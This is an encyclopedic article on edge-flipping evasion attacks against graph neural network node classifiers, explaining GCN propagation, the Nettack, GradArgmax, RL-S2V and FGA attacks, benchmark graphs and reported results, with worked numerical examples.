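# Edge-flipping evasion attacks on graph neural network node classifiers

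## Node classification and what the attacker may change

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, made up of nodes, the edges that link them, and a list of features for each node. One of its most common uses is node classification, in which only some nodes have labels and the model predicts a class for each of the others. An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to the graph so that the model misclassifies chosen nodes. An evasion attack takes place after training, when the model's parameters are fixed. The attacker changes only the graph used for prediction, typically by adding or deleting a few edges.

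Research on these attacks began with two papers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented Nettack, a greedy search on a simplified model. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented attacks on edges using reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and gradients.

Zügner and colleagues were concerned about spammers who plant false information in social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. Dai and colleagues, some of them at the payments company Ant Financial, described a credit model that gives people higher ratings if they have many creditworthy contacts. A criminal can easily add such contacts on Facebook or LinkedIn. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) simulates gangs that try to make their members look benign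 to detectors for spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud.

### From a citation network to a prediction

Most of the experiments use citation networks. In Cora, the best known, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each paper has 1,433 binary features, one per dictionary word, set to 1 if the word occurs in the paper. The classes are seven research topics. The feature matrix X has one row per paper, and the adjacency matrix A has an entry A_ij that is 1 if papers i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. An edge flip changes A_ij from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Because the edges have no direction, A_ji changes too, and the two changes count as one flip.

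The usual victim is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave its two-layer form as

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) · W⁽¹⁾ )

The weight matrices W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾, together called θ, are the parameters that training adjusts. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Softmax turns a node's class scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one, so row v of Z holds the class probabilities of node v. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, summed over the labelled nodes.

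Â is the adjacency matrix, rescaled after every node is given an edge to itself. Â_uv is 1/√(d_u d_v) if u and v share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise, where d_u is the number of u's neighbours plus one. For a target with three neighbours (d = 4), a neighbour with no other links (d = 2) enters the sum with weight 0.35, and a hub with 99 links (d = 100) enters with weight 0.05. Adding one edge to the target raises its d to 5 and reduces the weight of every existing neighbour by about a tenth.

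The formula also limits which nodes and edges can affect a prediction. Row u of the inner product ÂX is a weighted sum of the features of u and its direct neighbours. For a target node v, the second multiplication by Â takes a weighted sum of these rows over v and its neighbours, so only features from nodes within two hops reach v. An edge between a node two hops from v and a node farther away still shifts v's scores slightly, because it raises the nearer node's degree and so lowers its weight. An edge with both ends outside the two-hop neighbourhood has no effect.

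Links are worth attacking because they contribute a great deal to accuracy. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN classified 80% of nodes correctly, while a two-layer network that didn't use the links classified 56% correctly.

Other architectures differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours:

- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes a score for each neighbour from the features at both ends of the edge, and uses these learned scores as weights in place of the fixed 1/√(d_u d_v).
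- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, aggregates them (by a mean or a maximum, for instance) and appends the result to the node's own vector.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds up the neighbours' vectors without averaging, adds the node's own vector with a separate weight, and passes the total through a small neural network.

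In all of them, k layers reach k hops.

### The attack as an optimization problem

For a target node v with true class y, the attacker looks for a changed adjacency matrix A′ that solves

maximize L( f_θ(A′, X)_v , y )  subject to  Σ_{i<j} |A′_ij − A_ij| ≤ Δ

Here f_θ is the trained model with its parameters fixed, L is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse, and Δ is the budget, the largest number of flips the attacker may make. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) states the problem in essentially this form. The attacker wants a wrong prediction, but a search guided only by that yes-or-no outcome has no sign of progress until it succeeds. Attacks therefore maximize a smoother quantity, such as the cross-entropy at the target or the negative of the classification margin. The margin is the score of the true class minus the best score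 of any other class, so it is below zero when the model misclassifies the node.

Besides keeping the attack hard to notice, the budget helps keep the node's true label from changing. Enough changes to a paper's citations would turn it into a paper on another topic, and a classifier that assigned it the new topic would be correct. Dai and colleagues require the changed graph to remain equivalent to the original for the purpose of classification. A perfect classifier that could check this is rarely available, so they instead limit the number of changed edges and how far apart newly linked nodes may be.

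Trying every combination of edge flips quickly becomes impractical. A graph of 2,708 nodes has 2,708 × 2,707 / 2 = 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, each a possible flip, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of flips the attacker may make.

| Number of flips | Anywhere in the graph | Only on the target's own edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,665,278 | 2,707 |
| 2 | about 6.7 trillion | 3,662,571 |
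| 3 | about 8.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.3 billion |
| 5 | about 5.5 × 10³⁰ | about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

A computer that evaluated a thousand changed graphs per second would take about an hour to test all single flips and a little over 200 years to test all pairs. Exhaustive search is therefore feasible for one or two flips at the target itself, but infeasible for almost everything else. The two-hop rule removes many useless candidates, but not enough to change this. The attacker also cannot simply follow the gradient of the loss, as with the pixels of an image, because each entry of A must be either 0 or 1.

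### Evasion is not poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the model is trained or retrained on the changed graph. The parameters in the problem above then depend on A′, so the attacker has to anticipate the result of a full training run for each candidate graph. The same changed graph can be used for both evasion and poisoning. According to *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), researchers evaluate evasion on the already trained model and poisoning on the retrained one.

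Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning more realistic than evasion for node classification. The task is usually transductive, meaning that the test nodes are in the graph during training, without their labels, so changing a test node also changes the training data. In the inductive setting, test nodes such as new forum posts appear only after training, so a fixed model is a more natural assumption. Choi and colleagues likewise assume that fraud gangs act after the detector's training ends. Much of the evasion literature still uses the transductive setting.

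Many papers report evasion and poisoning results side by side, often under the same attack name. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), for example, uses Nettack and a second attack, Metattack, for both. The two sets of results are not interchangeable. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks in both settings in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. With a single flip against a GCN on the CiteSeer citation network, Nettack reached a misclassification rate of 28.1% in evasion and 36.4% in poisoning, while PR-BCD, an attack built for very large graphs, reached 34.5% and 34.3%. Mistaking Nettack's poisoning figure for an evasion figure would therefore wrongly rank it above PR-BCD. The gap between settings can be far larger against a defended model. On the Squirrel graph, the gradient attack FGA rose from 1.9% in evasion to 20.5%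 in poisoning against one such model.

### What the attacker controls and knows

A structure attack changes the adjacency matrix A, and a feature attack changes the feature matrix X. Zügner and colleagues also distinguish the target node from the attacker nodes, whose edges and features the attacker can alter. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker cannot alter the target and works through other nodes, as a fraudster might use hijacked accounts to improve the standing of an account he does not control.

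Choi and colleagues question whether flipping edges is realistic, because changing existing structure takes privileged access, and they have their gangs inject new nodes instead. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that large-scale modification easily sets off alarms. The objection is strong against an attacker who may link any two strangers or delete other people's connections, but much weaker against a user who adds links to his own account, the case Dai and colleagues had in mind.

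A local attack aims at one node. A global attack lowers accuracy over many nodes with one shared budget, so the attacker must also decide which nodes to use it on. Papers differ on what "targeted" means. Ngo and colleagues use it for attacks on chosen nodes, whatever wrong class results, but Dai and colleagues call their attack on a chosen node "non-targeted" because any wrong class counts as success.

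The labels for the attacker's knowledge are looser still. By the definitions of Ngo and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels, and can train a surrogate model to attack in the victim's place. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels. Dai and colleagues instead grade attackers by what the victim model returns to them:

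1. everything, including gradients (white-box);
2. predictions with confidence scores;
3. predicted labels only;
4. answers for some samples only, while the attack must succeed on others.

They count the last three as black-box. Choi and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model, which Ngo and colleagues would call gray-box. Readers therefore need to know which of these settings was used before they can interpret the success rate of a "black-box attack".

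A real fraudster would rarely have white-box access to the model. Geisler and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are still worth studying because they show how a model behaves under worst-case changes, which a defender needs to know.

### The standard test graphs

Six graphs recur in the experiments. The sizes of the first three come from Kipf and Welling, and those of the other three come from Ngo and colleagues.

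| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 3,132 | 5 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 3,148 | 5 |

The first four are homophilic citation networks, meaning that linked papers mostly share a topic. Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, which is 140 for Cora and 60 for PubMed. Later work often uses other splits; Ngo and colleagues train on 10% of the nodes. Datasets with the same or similar names can also differ. Zügner and colleagues used Cora-ML, which is a different graph from Cora and has 2,810 nodes, and a version of CiteSeer cut down to its largest connected part, which has 2,110. Ogbn-arxiv, which covers computer-science papers, is used to test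 scale because it has about 14 billion possible single flips.

Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilic, meaning that linked nodes mostly belong to different classes. Their nodes are English Wikipedia articles, their edges are links between articles, and the class is one of five levels of monthly traffic. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found that more than half of the nodes in each dataset are duplicates, with the same traffic figure and the same outgoing links as another node. Without them, 890 nodes remain in Chameleon and 2,223 in Squirrel. Duplicates of the same article appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can classify a test node by matching its neighbourhood to that of a training node. GraphSAGE classified 75% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46% of the other nodes.

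Researchers still use the original versions. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) treats them as standard and reports the filtered ones separately. A GCN classifies only about 35% of nodes correctly on either filtered graph. The node counts that Ngo and colleagues list also match the unfiltered graphs. The choice of version matters for attacks because experimenters usually pick their targets among nodes that the model classifies correctly. At GraphSAGE's rates, about seven in ten such nodes in the original Chameleon would be duplicates.

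None of the six graphs comes from fraud detection. According to Choi and colleagues, fraudulent nodes are rare and tend to link to benign ones, and specialized detectors account for this. A successful attack on a GCN on Cora is therefore at best indirect evidence about attacks on fraud detectors.

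## Nettack: greedy search on a linearized model

Nettack is a local attack that makes one change at a time until it uses up its budget. At each step it scores every permitted change to the current graph and applies the one that most damages the target's prediction. Scoring thousands of candidates per step would be slow on a full GCN, so Zügner and colleagues search on a simpler model, for which they can compute the exact effect of an edge flip very quickly.

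Nettack is a gray-box attack. According to *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), the attacker knows the graph, the features and the labels, but not the victim model's architecture or parameters.

### The surrogate and its loss

The attacker trains a surrogate, which is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between the layers. The two weight matrices then stand side by side and merge into a single matrix W, with one row per feature and one column per class:

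Z = softmax( Â² X W )

Training takes place once, on the clean graph, and W stays fixed from then on. The softmax can be dropped as well. It divides the exponentiated scores of all classes by the same total, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. For a target v with class y, this leaves the surrogate loss

L_s = max_{c≠y} [Â²XW]_vc − [Â²XW]_vy

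This is the surrogate's classification margin with the sign reversed, so a value above zero means a misclassification.

Row u of XW holds the class scores that node u's own words would give it. The logits of the target v are a weighted sum of these rows, with weights from row v of Â². XW does not depend on the edges, so an edge flip changes only the weights. For a given rival class, let s_u be node u's score for the rival minus its score for the target's true class. The quantity to maximize is Σ_u [Â²]_vu · s_u.

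Nettack keeps W fixed during the search, so it computes an evasion attack, although Zügner and colleagues mostly tested the changed graphs on retrained models. They explain in a 2019 summary that training the surrogate only on the clean graph makes the problem easier to optimize. A change that fools the linear surrogate is not mathematically guaranteed to fool a GCN with its ReLU in place, so the case for using the surrogate rests on experiments.

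### The search, step by step

1. List the permitted changes. Each must involve an attacker node and pass the two tests described below.
2. For every edge flip on the list, compute the value that L_s would have after the flip.
3. For every feature flip on the list, compute the same value from a gradient.
4. Apply the single change with the highest value, whether it is an edge or a feature.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the budget Δ runs out.

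Edges and features draw on the same budget, so adding a link and adding a word each cost one unit.

The gradient in step 3 does not introduce the error that gradients cause for edges, where a flip from 0 to 1 also changes the degrees and so the effect of the flip itself. With the edges held fixed, the logits are linear in X, so the slope gives the exact effect of a full flip. For word i at node u and rival class c, the slope is

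[Â²]_vu · ( W_ic − W_iy )

Nettack adds a missing word if this value is positive and removes an existing word if it is negative. The value is exact as long as c remains the strongest rival. If another class overtakes c, the true loss is higher than estimated. Ngo and colleagues describe Nettack as using gradient information from a trained GCN, but that description applies only to the feature flips.

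For a direct attack on a node in Cora with a budget of five, Nettack scores about 13,500 edge flips, whereas an exhaustive search would score 1.2 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Because Nettack's search is greedy, it can miss a pair of flips that are strong together but weak separately.

### A worked example

As an example, consider a graph with eight nodes and two classes. The target, node 1, has edges to nodes 2 and 3, which have no other neighbours. Node 4 is isolated. Node 5 has edges to nodes 6, 7 and 8, which have no other neighbours. The scores s_u are 0 for node 1, −1 for nodes 2 and 3, and +1 for nodes 4 to 8. The target's neighbours thus support the true class, and every node outside its neighbourhood supports the rival.

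Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, expand the entries of Â² into sums over shared neighbours, which makes the score easy to compute by hand. In a slightly more general form,

[Â²]_uv = ( 1/√(d_u d_v) ) · Σ_k 1/d_k

As before, d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. The sum runs over every node k that can be the middle stop of a two-step walk from u to v, where staying in place counts as a step. The two such walks from node 1 to node 2 are to stay and then move (k = 1) or to move and then stay (k = 2). With d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 2, the entry is (1/3 + 1/2)/√6 = 0.340. The entry for node 3 is the same, so the clean score is −0.340 − 0.340 = −0.68, and the surrogate classifies the target correctly.

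Leaving features and the two tests aside, these are the possible flips in a direct attack:

| Edge flip at the target | Score as the first flip | Score as the second flip, after linking to node 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the edge to node 2 or 3 | −0.50 | +0.04 |
| Link to a leaf of node 5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Link to node 4 | −0.27 | +0.05 |
| Link to node 5 | −0.22 | |

Linking to node 4 raises d₁ to 4, which lowers the weight of each old neighbour from 0.340 to 0.265. Node 4 enters with the same weight and the opposite sign, so the total is −0.265. Node 5 has more links, so it enters with a weight of only 0.101. But its three leaves are now two hops from the target, and each contributes another 0.071. Node 5 and its leaves together add 0.313, so the total becomes −0.53 + 0.31 = −0.22.

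Nettack therefore links the target to node 5 first and then to node 4. These two flips bring the score to about +0.05, so the target is misclassified. No other pair of flips at the target gives a higher score, so the greedy choice is also the best one in this graph.

The search continues after the first misclassification. In the experiments the budget is the target's degree plus two, which is four flips here. The third flip deletes the edge to node 2 and raises the score to +0.31, and the fourth deletes the edge to node 3 and raises it to +0.72. A wide margin helps the attacker because the victim differs from the surrogate. But the four flips, though a tiny change to the whole graph, have replaced both of the target's original neighbours with two from the other class, so its true label may have changed as well.

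Nettack scores feature flips on the same scale as these edge flips. The target's own words have weight [Â²]₁₁ = (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 0.444. Suppose a missing word favours the rival class by 0.5, meaning W_ic − W_iy = 0.5. Adding it to the target would raise the score by 0.22. The best edge flip raises the score by 0.46, so Nettack would choose a word first only if it favoured the rival by more than about 1.04.

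### Updating Â² in constant time

Recomputing the target's row of Â² from scratch for every candidate would be too slow. The formula for its entries shows why this is unnecessary. When an edge between nodes m and n appears or disappears, only d_m and d_n change, and any two-step walk that uses the edge has m or n as its middle stop. At most two terms of the sum therefore change, along with the factor in front:

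[Â′²]_uv = ( √(d_u d_v) · [Â²]_uv − old terms for m and n + new terms for m and n ) / √(d′_u d′_v)

Primes mark values after the flip. The work for one entry is the same however large the graph is.

Linking node 1 to node 5 in the example illustrates the update. Before the link is added, √(d₁d₂) · [Â²]₁₂ for node 2 is 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.833. The first term becomes 1/4 because node 1 gains a neighbour, so the sum falls to 0.75. Dividing by √(4 × 2) gives the new weight, 0.265. A leaf of node 5 previously had weight zero. Its sum now has one term, 1/5, for the walk through node 5, and dividing by √(4 × 2) gives a weight of 0.071.

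The running time of the whole attack is

O( Δ · |𝒜| · ( N · h + D ) )

where |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes, h the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and D the number of features. In each of Δ rounds, every attacker node has up to N possible edge flips, and each flip requires updates to about h entries. A feature flip takes constant time. With 2,810 nodes and a two-hop neighbourhood of 50, a direct attack makes about 140,000 entry updates per round, which is little work for a computer. But the cost grows with the number of nodes even though the target's neighbourhood may stay the same, since every node in the graph is a possible new neighbour.

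### Keeping the changes inconspicuous

Nettack tests edge changes and word changes separately and discards any that fail. The edge test protects the degree distribution, which in many real networks roughly follows a power law, with the share of nodes of degree d proportional to d^(−α). Nettack fits one power law to the degrees in the clean graph, one to those in the changed graph and one to both sets together. It then computes Λ = 2 · (l_clean + l_changed − l_both), where l is the log-likelihood of each fit. A value near zero means that a single power law describes the two graphs about as well as two separate ones. The limit is 0.004. This is very strict, because two random samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. The word test lets Nettack remove any word, but add one only if it co-occurs elsewhere in the data with enough of the node's existing words. To measure this,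 a random walker starts at one of the node's words and moves to a random word that co-occurs with it somewhere in the graph. The probability of reaching the new word must be more than half of the highest value possible for that node. Stopwords co-occur with almost everything, so they contribute little to this probability.

Both tests are fast. Nettack can work out the permitted words in advance, and updating Λ also takes constant time because an edge flip changes only two degrees. According to the project page at the Technical University of Munich, a sign error in the published likelihood formula was corrected in both the paper and the code in December 2021. Results from earlier versions of the code may therefore depend on a slightly different edge test.

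The word test changed which words the attack chose. For papers on neural networks, the most frequent additions included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference" with the test, and "efforts", "david" and "averages" without it. The first group would stand out less in a machine-learning abstract.

### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues attacked nodes in Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links and no node features. In each graph they labelled 20% of the nodes, half for training the surrogate and half for deciding when to stop training. From the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they chose 40 targets: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. They did this for five random splits, giving 200 targets per graph. The budget for each attack was the target's degree plus two.

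The changes then had to work on three other models:

- a standard GCN;
- Column Network, a different neural network that also combines information from neighbours;
- DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from the links alone, followed by a logistic regression that predicts the class.

Two simpler direct attacks, which changed only edges, served as comparisons. The gradient attack chose flips by the gradient of the loss, and the random attack linked the target to random nodes from other classes. The influencer version of Nettack could change only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target.

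The following results are for retrained models, so they measure poisoning rather than evasion. After each attack, the experimenters trained the victim model ten times on the changed graph and recorded how often it still classified the target correctly. A lower rate means a stronger attack.

| Graph | Victim | Clean graph | Nettack, direct | Gradient, direct | Random, direct | Nettack, influencer |
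|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| CiteSeer | Column Network | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| CiteSeer | DeepWalk | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
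| PolBlogs | Column Network | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The clean-graph figures for Column Network and DeepWalk follow the conference poster of Zügner and colleagues. The paper has them the other way round, almost certainly by mistake, because that order would mean the influencer attack on PolBlogs raised DeepWalk's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.91. The conference slides also give DeepWalk's clean accuracy on Cora-ML as 83.8%, as the poster does. The 2019 summary keeps the poster's order but changes a few values. The largest change is to Column Network's clean accuracy on PolBlogs, which becomes 0.82, so the attack on that model may have been more effective than the table suggests.

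It is also unclear which graph the name Cora-ML refers to. The paper lists 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, whereas the slides list 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 features. The ordinary Cora graph also has 1,433 features, so anyone trying to reproduce the results should check which file the code loads.

On Cora-ML, Nettack reduced the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly from 0.90 to 0.01. Not all of this drop is due to Nettack's careful scoring, since the gradient attack reached 0.03 with the same budget and even random links to other classes reduced the share to 0.61. Nettack could also change words, unlike the gradient attack, so the fairest comparison is on PolBlogs, which has no words to change. There Nettack reduced the share to 0.06, while the gradient attack reached only 0.41 and did worse than random links. This is the strongest evidence in the table for scoring edge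 flips exactly.

### The missing evasion figure

The paper's only evasion result is a plot for the GCN on Cora-ML, with one dot for each target's classification margin and no percentage given. Zügner and colleagues call the direct attacks extremely successful and add that almost every target was misclassified even after retraining. The influencer attacks were weaker but worked for both evasion and poisoning. The rest of the paper reports only poisoning results, a setting Zügner and colleagues considered harder and more realistic.

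An attack that survives retraining does not always work at least as well on a fixed model, so 0.01 is not necessarily an upper limit for evasion. The plot is consistent with that limit, but Nettack's single flips on CiteSeer did better in poisoning than in evasion when Ngo and colleagues retested them. The results by degree and for partial knowledge, below, are also for retrained models.

### Well-connected targets

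The paper also groups the targets by degree and gives the share classified correctly before and after a direct attack:

| Target's degree | Clean graph | After Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.000 | 0.014 |
| 21 to 100 | 1.000 | 0.036 |
| 100 or more | 1.000 | 0.050 |

Well-connected nodes were slightly harder to attack, but the differences were small because the budget grew with the degree. The attacker could make four changes when the target had two neighbours and 102 when it had 100. The table is therefore little evidence of how well extra neighbours protect a node against a fixed number of flips.

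### Attacking through the neighbours

Influencer attacks were much weaker. On the GCN they left 67% of the targets correctly classified on Cora-ML, 62% on CiteSeer and 86% on PolBlogs. Random links at the target did more damage than optimized changes at its neighbours in every row of the results table, so control over the target's own links mattered more than a good search method.

The worked example shows why indirect attacks are weaker. If the attacker controls node 2 and leaves its edge to the target in place, the best new link is from node 2 to node 4. This raises the target's score from −0.68 to −0.43, whereas the best direct flip raises it to −0.22. Node 4's influence has to pass through node 2, which reduces its weight to 0.136. Linking node 2 to node 5 raises the score only to −0.48, because the three leaves are then three hops from the target and a two-layer model cannot reach them.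 PolBlogs was particularly resistant, probably because its blogs have 27 neighbours on average, so five neighbours are usually only a small part of a target's neighbourhood.

Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, reran Nettack with edge flips only and found the same difference. They retrained the models after each attack and counted the flips needed to get each of 25 randomly chosen targets misclassified, over five trials. Direct attacks often needed only one or two flips, while influencer attacks needed more.

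Miller and colleagues also found that nodes with many labelled neighbours were more likely to be classified correctly, so they chose the training set to give as many of the remaining nodes as possible at least a few labelled neighbours. On CiteSeer, this more than doubled the number of flips that influencer attacks needed at several success rates. It helped less against direct attacks, and on PubMed a random training set was more robust.

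### Knowing only part of the graph

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the entire graph. Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with only part of Cora, starting with the target's direct neighbours, then adding the nodes two hops away, and so on until the part reached a chosen size. They trained the surrogate and chose the changes using this part alone, then copied the changes into the full graph before training the GCN.

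Direct attacks did serious damage even when the attacker could see only 10% of the graph, although they needed the fewest changes when the whole graph was visible. Influencer attacks needed more changes and about 75% of the graph. The 10% sample favoured the attacker because it consisted of the nodes closest to the target, which determine its prediction. The experiment does not cover an attacker who knows a random tenth of the graph and would often be missing some of the target's own neighbours.

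### Traces that the attack leaves

The edge test compares degree distributions across the whole graph, so it can pass changes that look odd around a single node. An extended version of the paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), looked for patterns in the changes as a first step toward detecting them. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector using successful Nettack attacks on four graphs. They described each target by 17 measures of its position and two-hop neighbourhood, such as its degree and the average degree of its neighbours. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish attacked nodes from clean ones. Its accuracy was 82.5% on Cora, 81.9% on CiteSeer, 83.1% on PubMed and 91.3% on PolBlogs. Four of the measures were enough for nearly the same accuracy.

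The most informative measures also showed that nodes attacked by Nettack tended to gain neighbours, and that their neighbours had fewer links on average than before. This fits the formula for Â², in which a node with few links gets a larger weight. Nettack does not always prefer the node with fewer links, though. In the worked example, node 5 had three links but was a better choice than the isolated node 4, because node 5's leaves supported the rival class too. On PolBlogs, where nodes with few links are scarce, the attack more often created shared neighbours between the target and other nodes.

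The detector's 82.5% accuracy shows that the changes are detectable, but a defender could not use it in practice. If the test data contained equal numbers of attacked and clean nodes, the detector's accuracy and precision on Cora imply that it wrongly flagged about one clean node in five. At that rate, it would raise more than 500 false alarms across all 2,708 papers while looking for a single attacked node. The detector was also trained on labelled examples of Nettack, which a defender facing an unknown attack would not have.

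## Ranking single edges by gradient

Nettack can score every edge flip exactly only because its surrogate is linear. A gradient attack works on any network that can be trained by backpropagation. It treats each entry A_ij of the adjacency matrix as an ordinary number that could also be 0.3 or 0.9, and computes the slope ∂L/∂A_ij, which is the rate at which the loss at the target would grow if the entry rose slightly. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the slopes for all pairs of nodes. The estimated benefit of a flip is

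(1 − 2A_ij) · ∂L/∂A_ij

The first factor is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a positive slope favours adding an edge and a negative slope favours deleting one. The method's weakness is that an entry can only jump from 0 to 1 or back, and the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the effect of that jump.

### GradArgmax and RL-S2V

GradArgmax, the white-box attack of Dai and colleagues, applies this rule directly. A graph neural network normally sums only over a node's neighbours, so a missing edge would have no slope. Dai and colleagues therefore let every node receive a message from every other node, multiplied by a coefficient that is 1 for linked pairs and 0 otherwise. The attacker flips the pair with the largest absolute slope, skipping any flip that the sign rules out, and repeats until the budget runs out. Because every pair needs a slope, the amount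 of computation grows with the square of the number of nodes.

Their second attack, RL-S2V, is for an attacker who sees only predicted labels and so has no gradients. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which moves lead to a reward. Each move is an edge flip. The attacker picks one end of the edge and then the other, which leaves about 2N options to score in a graph of N nodes, instead of N². After the last move, the reward is +1 if the victim model misclassifies the target and −1 otherwise. A small graph neural network, trained on many targets, predicts the final reward of each choice, and the attacker takes the choice with the highest prediction.

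Dai and colleagues tested both as evasion attacks on a fixed GCN. The attacker could delete one edge within two hops of the target. They used three citation networks and Finance, a 2.4-million-node graph of one day's e-commerce transactions, on which the model classifies transactions as normal or abnormal. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent.

| Attack | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
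|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| GradArgmax | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| RL-S2V | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

Exhaustive search finds the largest drop that any single deletion can cause. GradArgmax achieved more than 90% of that drop on the citation networks, but only about two-thirds of it on Finance, where RL-S2V came much closer to the maximum.

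RL-S2V can also attack new targets without querying the victim about them. On 500 such nodes in Cora, it reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%. Random deletion reduced it to 78.4%, and the best possible deletions to 70.8%.

### FGA: a new gradient after every flip

*Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA). The attacker trains a GCN on the clean graph and computes the gradient of the target node's cross-entropy loss with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix A. Since A_ij and A_ji represent the same edge, FGA averages their two gradients. It then flips the permitted node pair with the largest absolute average, recomputes the gradients on the changed graph, and repeats.

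Chen and colleagues attacked 20 random nodes from each class with up to 20 flips per target. They compared direct, indirect (influencer) and unrestricted versions of FGA. Each cell shows the success rate against a GCN, followed by the average number of flips, which counts each failed attack as 20 flips.

| Graph | FGA, direct | FGA, indirect | FGA, unrestricted | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100%, 3.2 | 88%, 6.8 | 100%, 2.5 | 93%, 6.1 |
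| CiteSeer | 100%, 3.9 | 91%, 7.7 | 100%, 3.5 | 88%, 6.9 |
| PolBlogs | 86%, 8.8 | 26%, 17.6 | 88%, 8.4 | 83%, 11.9 |

Zhu and colleagues list FGA as an evasion attack, but these figures are for a GCN that Chen and colleagues retrained on the changed graph. The budget of 20 flips was also very large. A paper in Cora has about four links on average, so 20 flips are enough to remove all of them and add about 16 new ones.

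The figures also do not show that gradients are better than Nettack's exact scores, because Nettack had to preserve the degree distribution and FGA did not. On PolBlogs, Zügner and colleagues had found their own gradient attack much weaker than Nettack. The two experiments used different budgets and targets, so they do not establish which approach is better.

### How a slope misjudges a flip

A very small model shows the error. Suppose the target's score is the plain average of its own value, 0, and the values of its two neighbours, both −1. The score is −0.667, and the attacker wants to raise it.

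| Flip | Gain predicted by the slope | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neighbour with value +1 | 0.556 | 0.417 |
| Delete a neighbour with value −1 | 0.111 | 0.167 |

The gradient makes the insertion look five times as good as the deletion, when it is only 2.5 times as good. Each further increment of an inserted edge has less effect than the first because the insertion enlarges the group over which the model averages, while each further increment of a deletion has more effect because the group shrinks.

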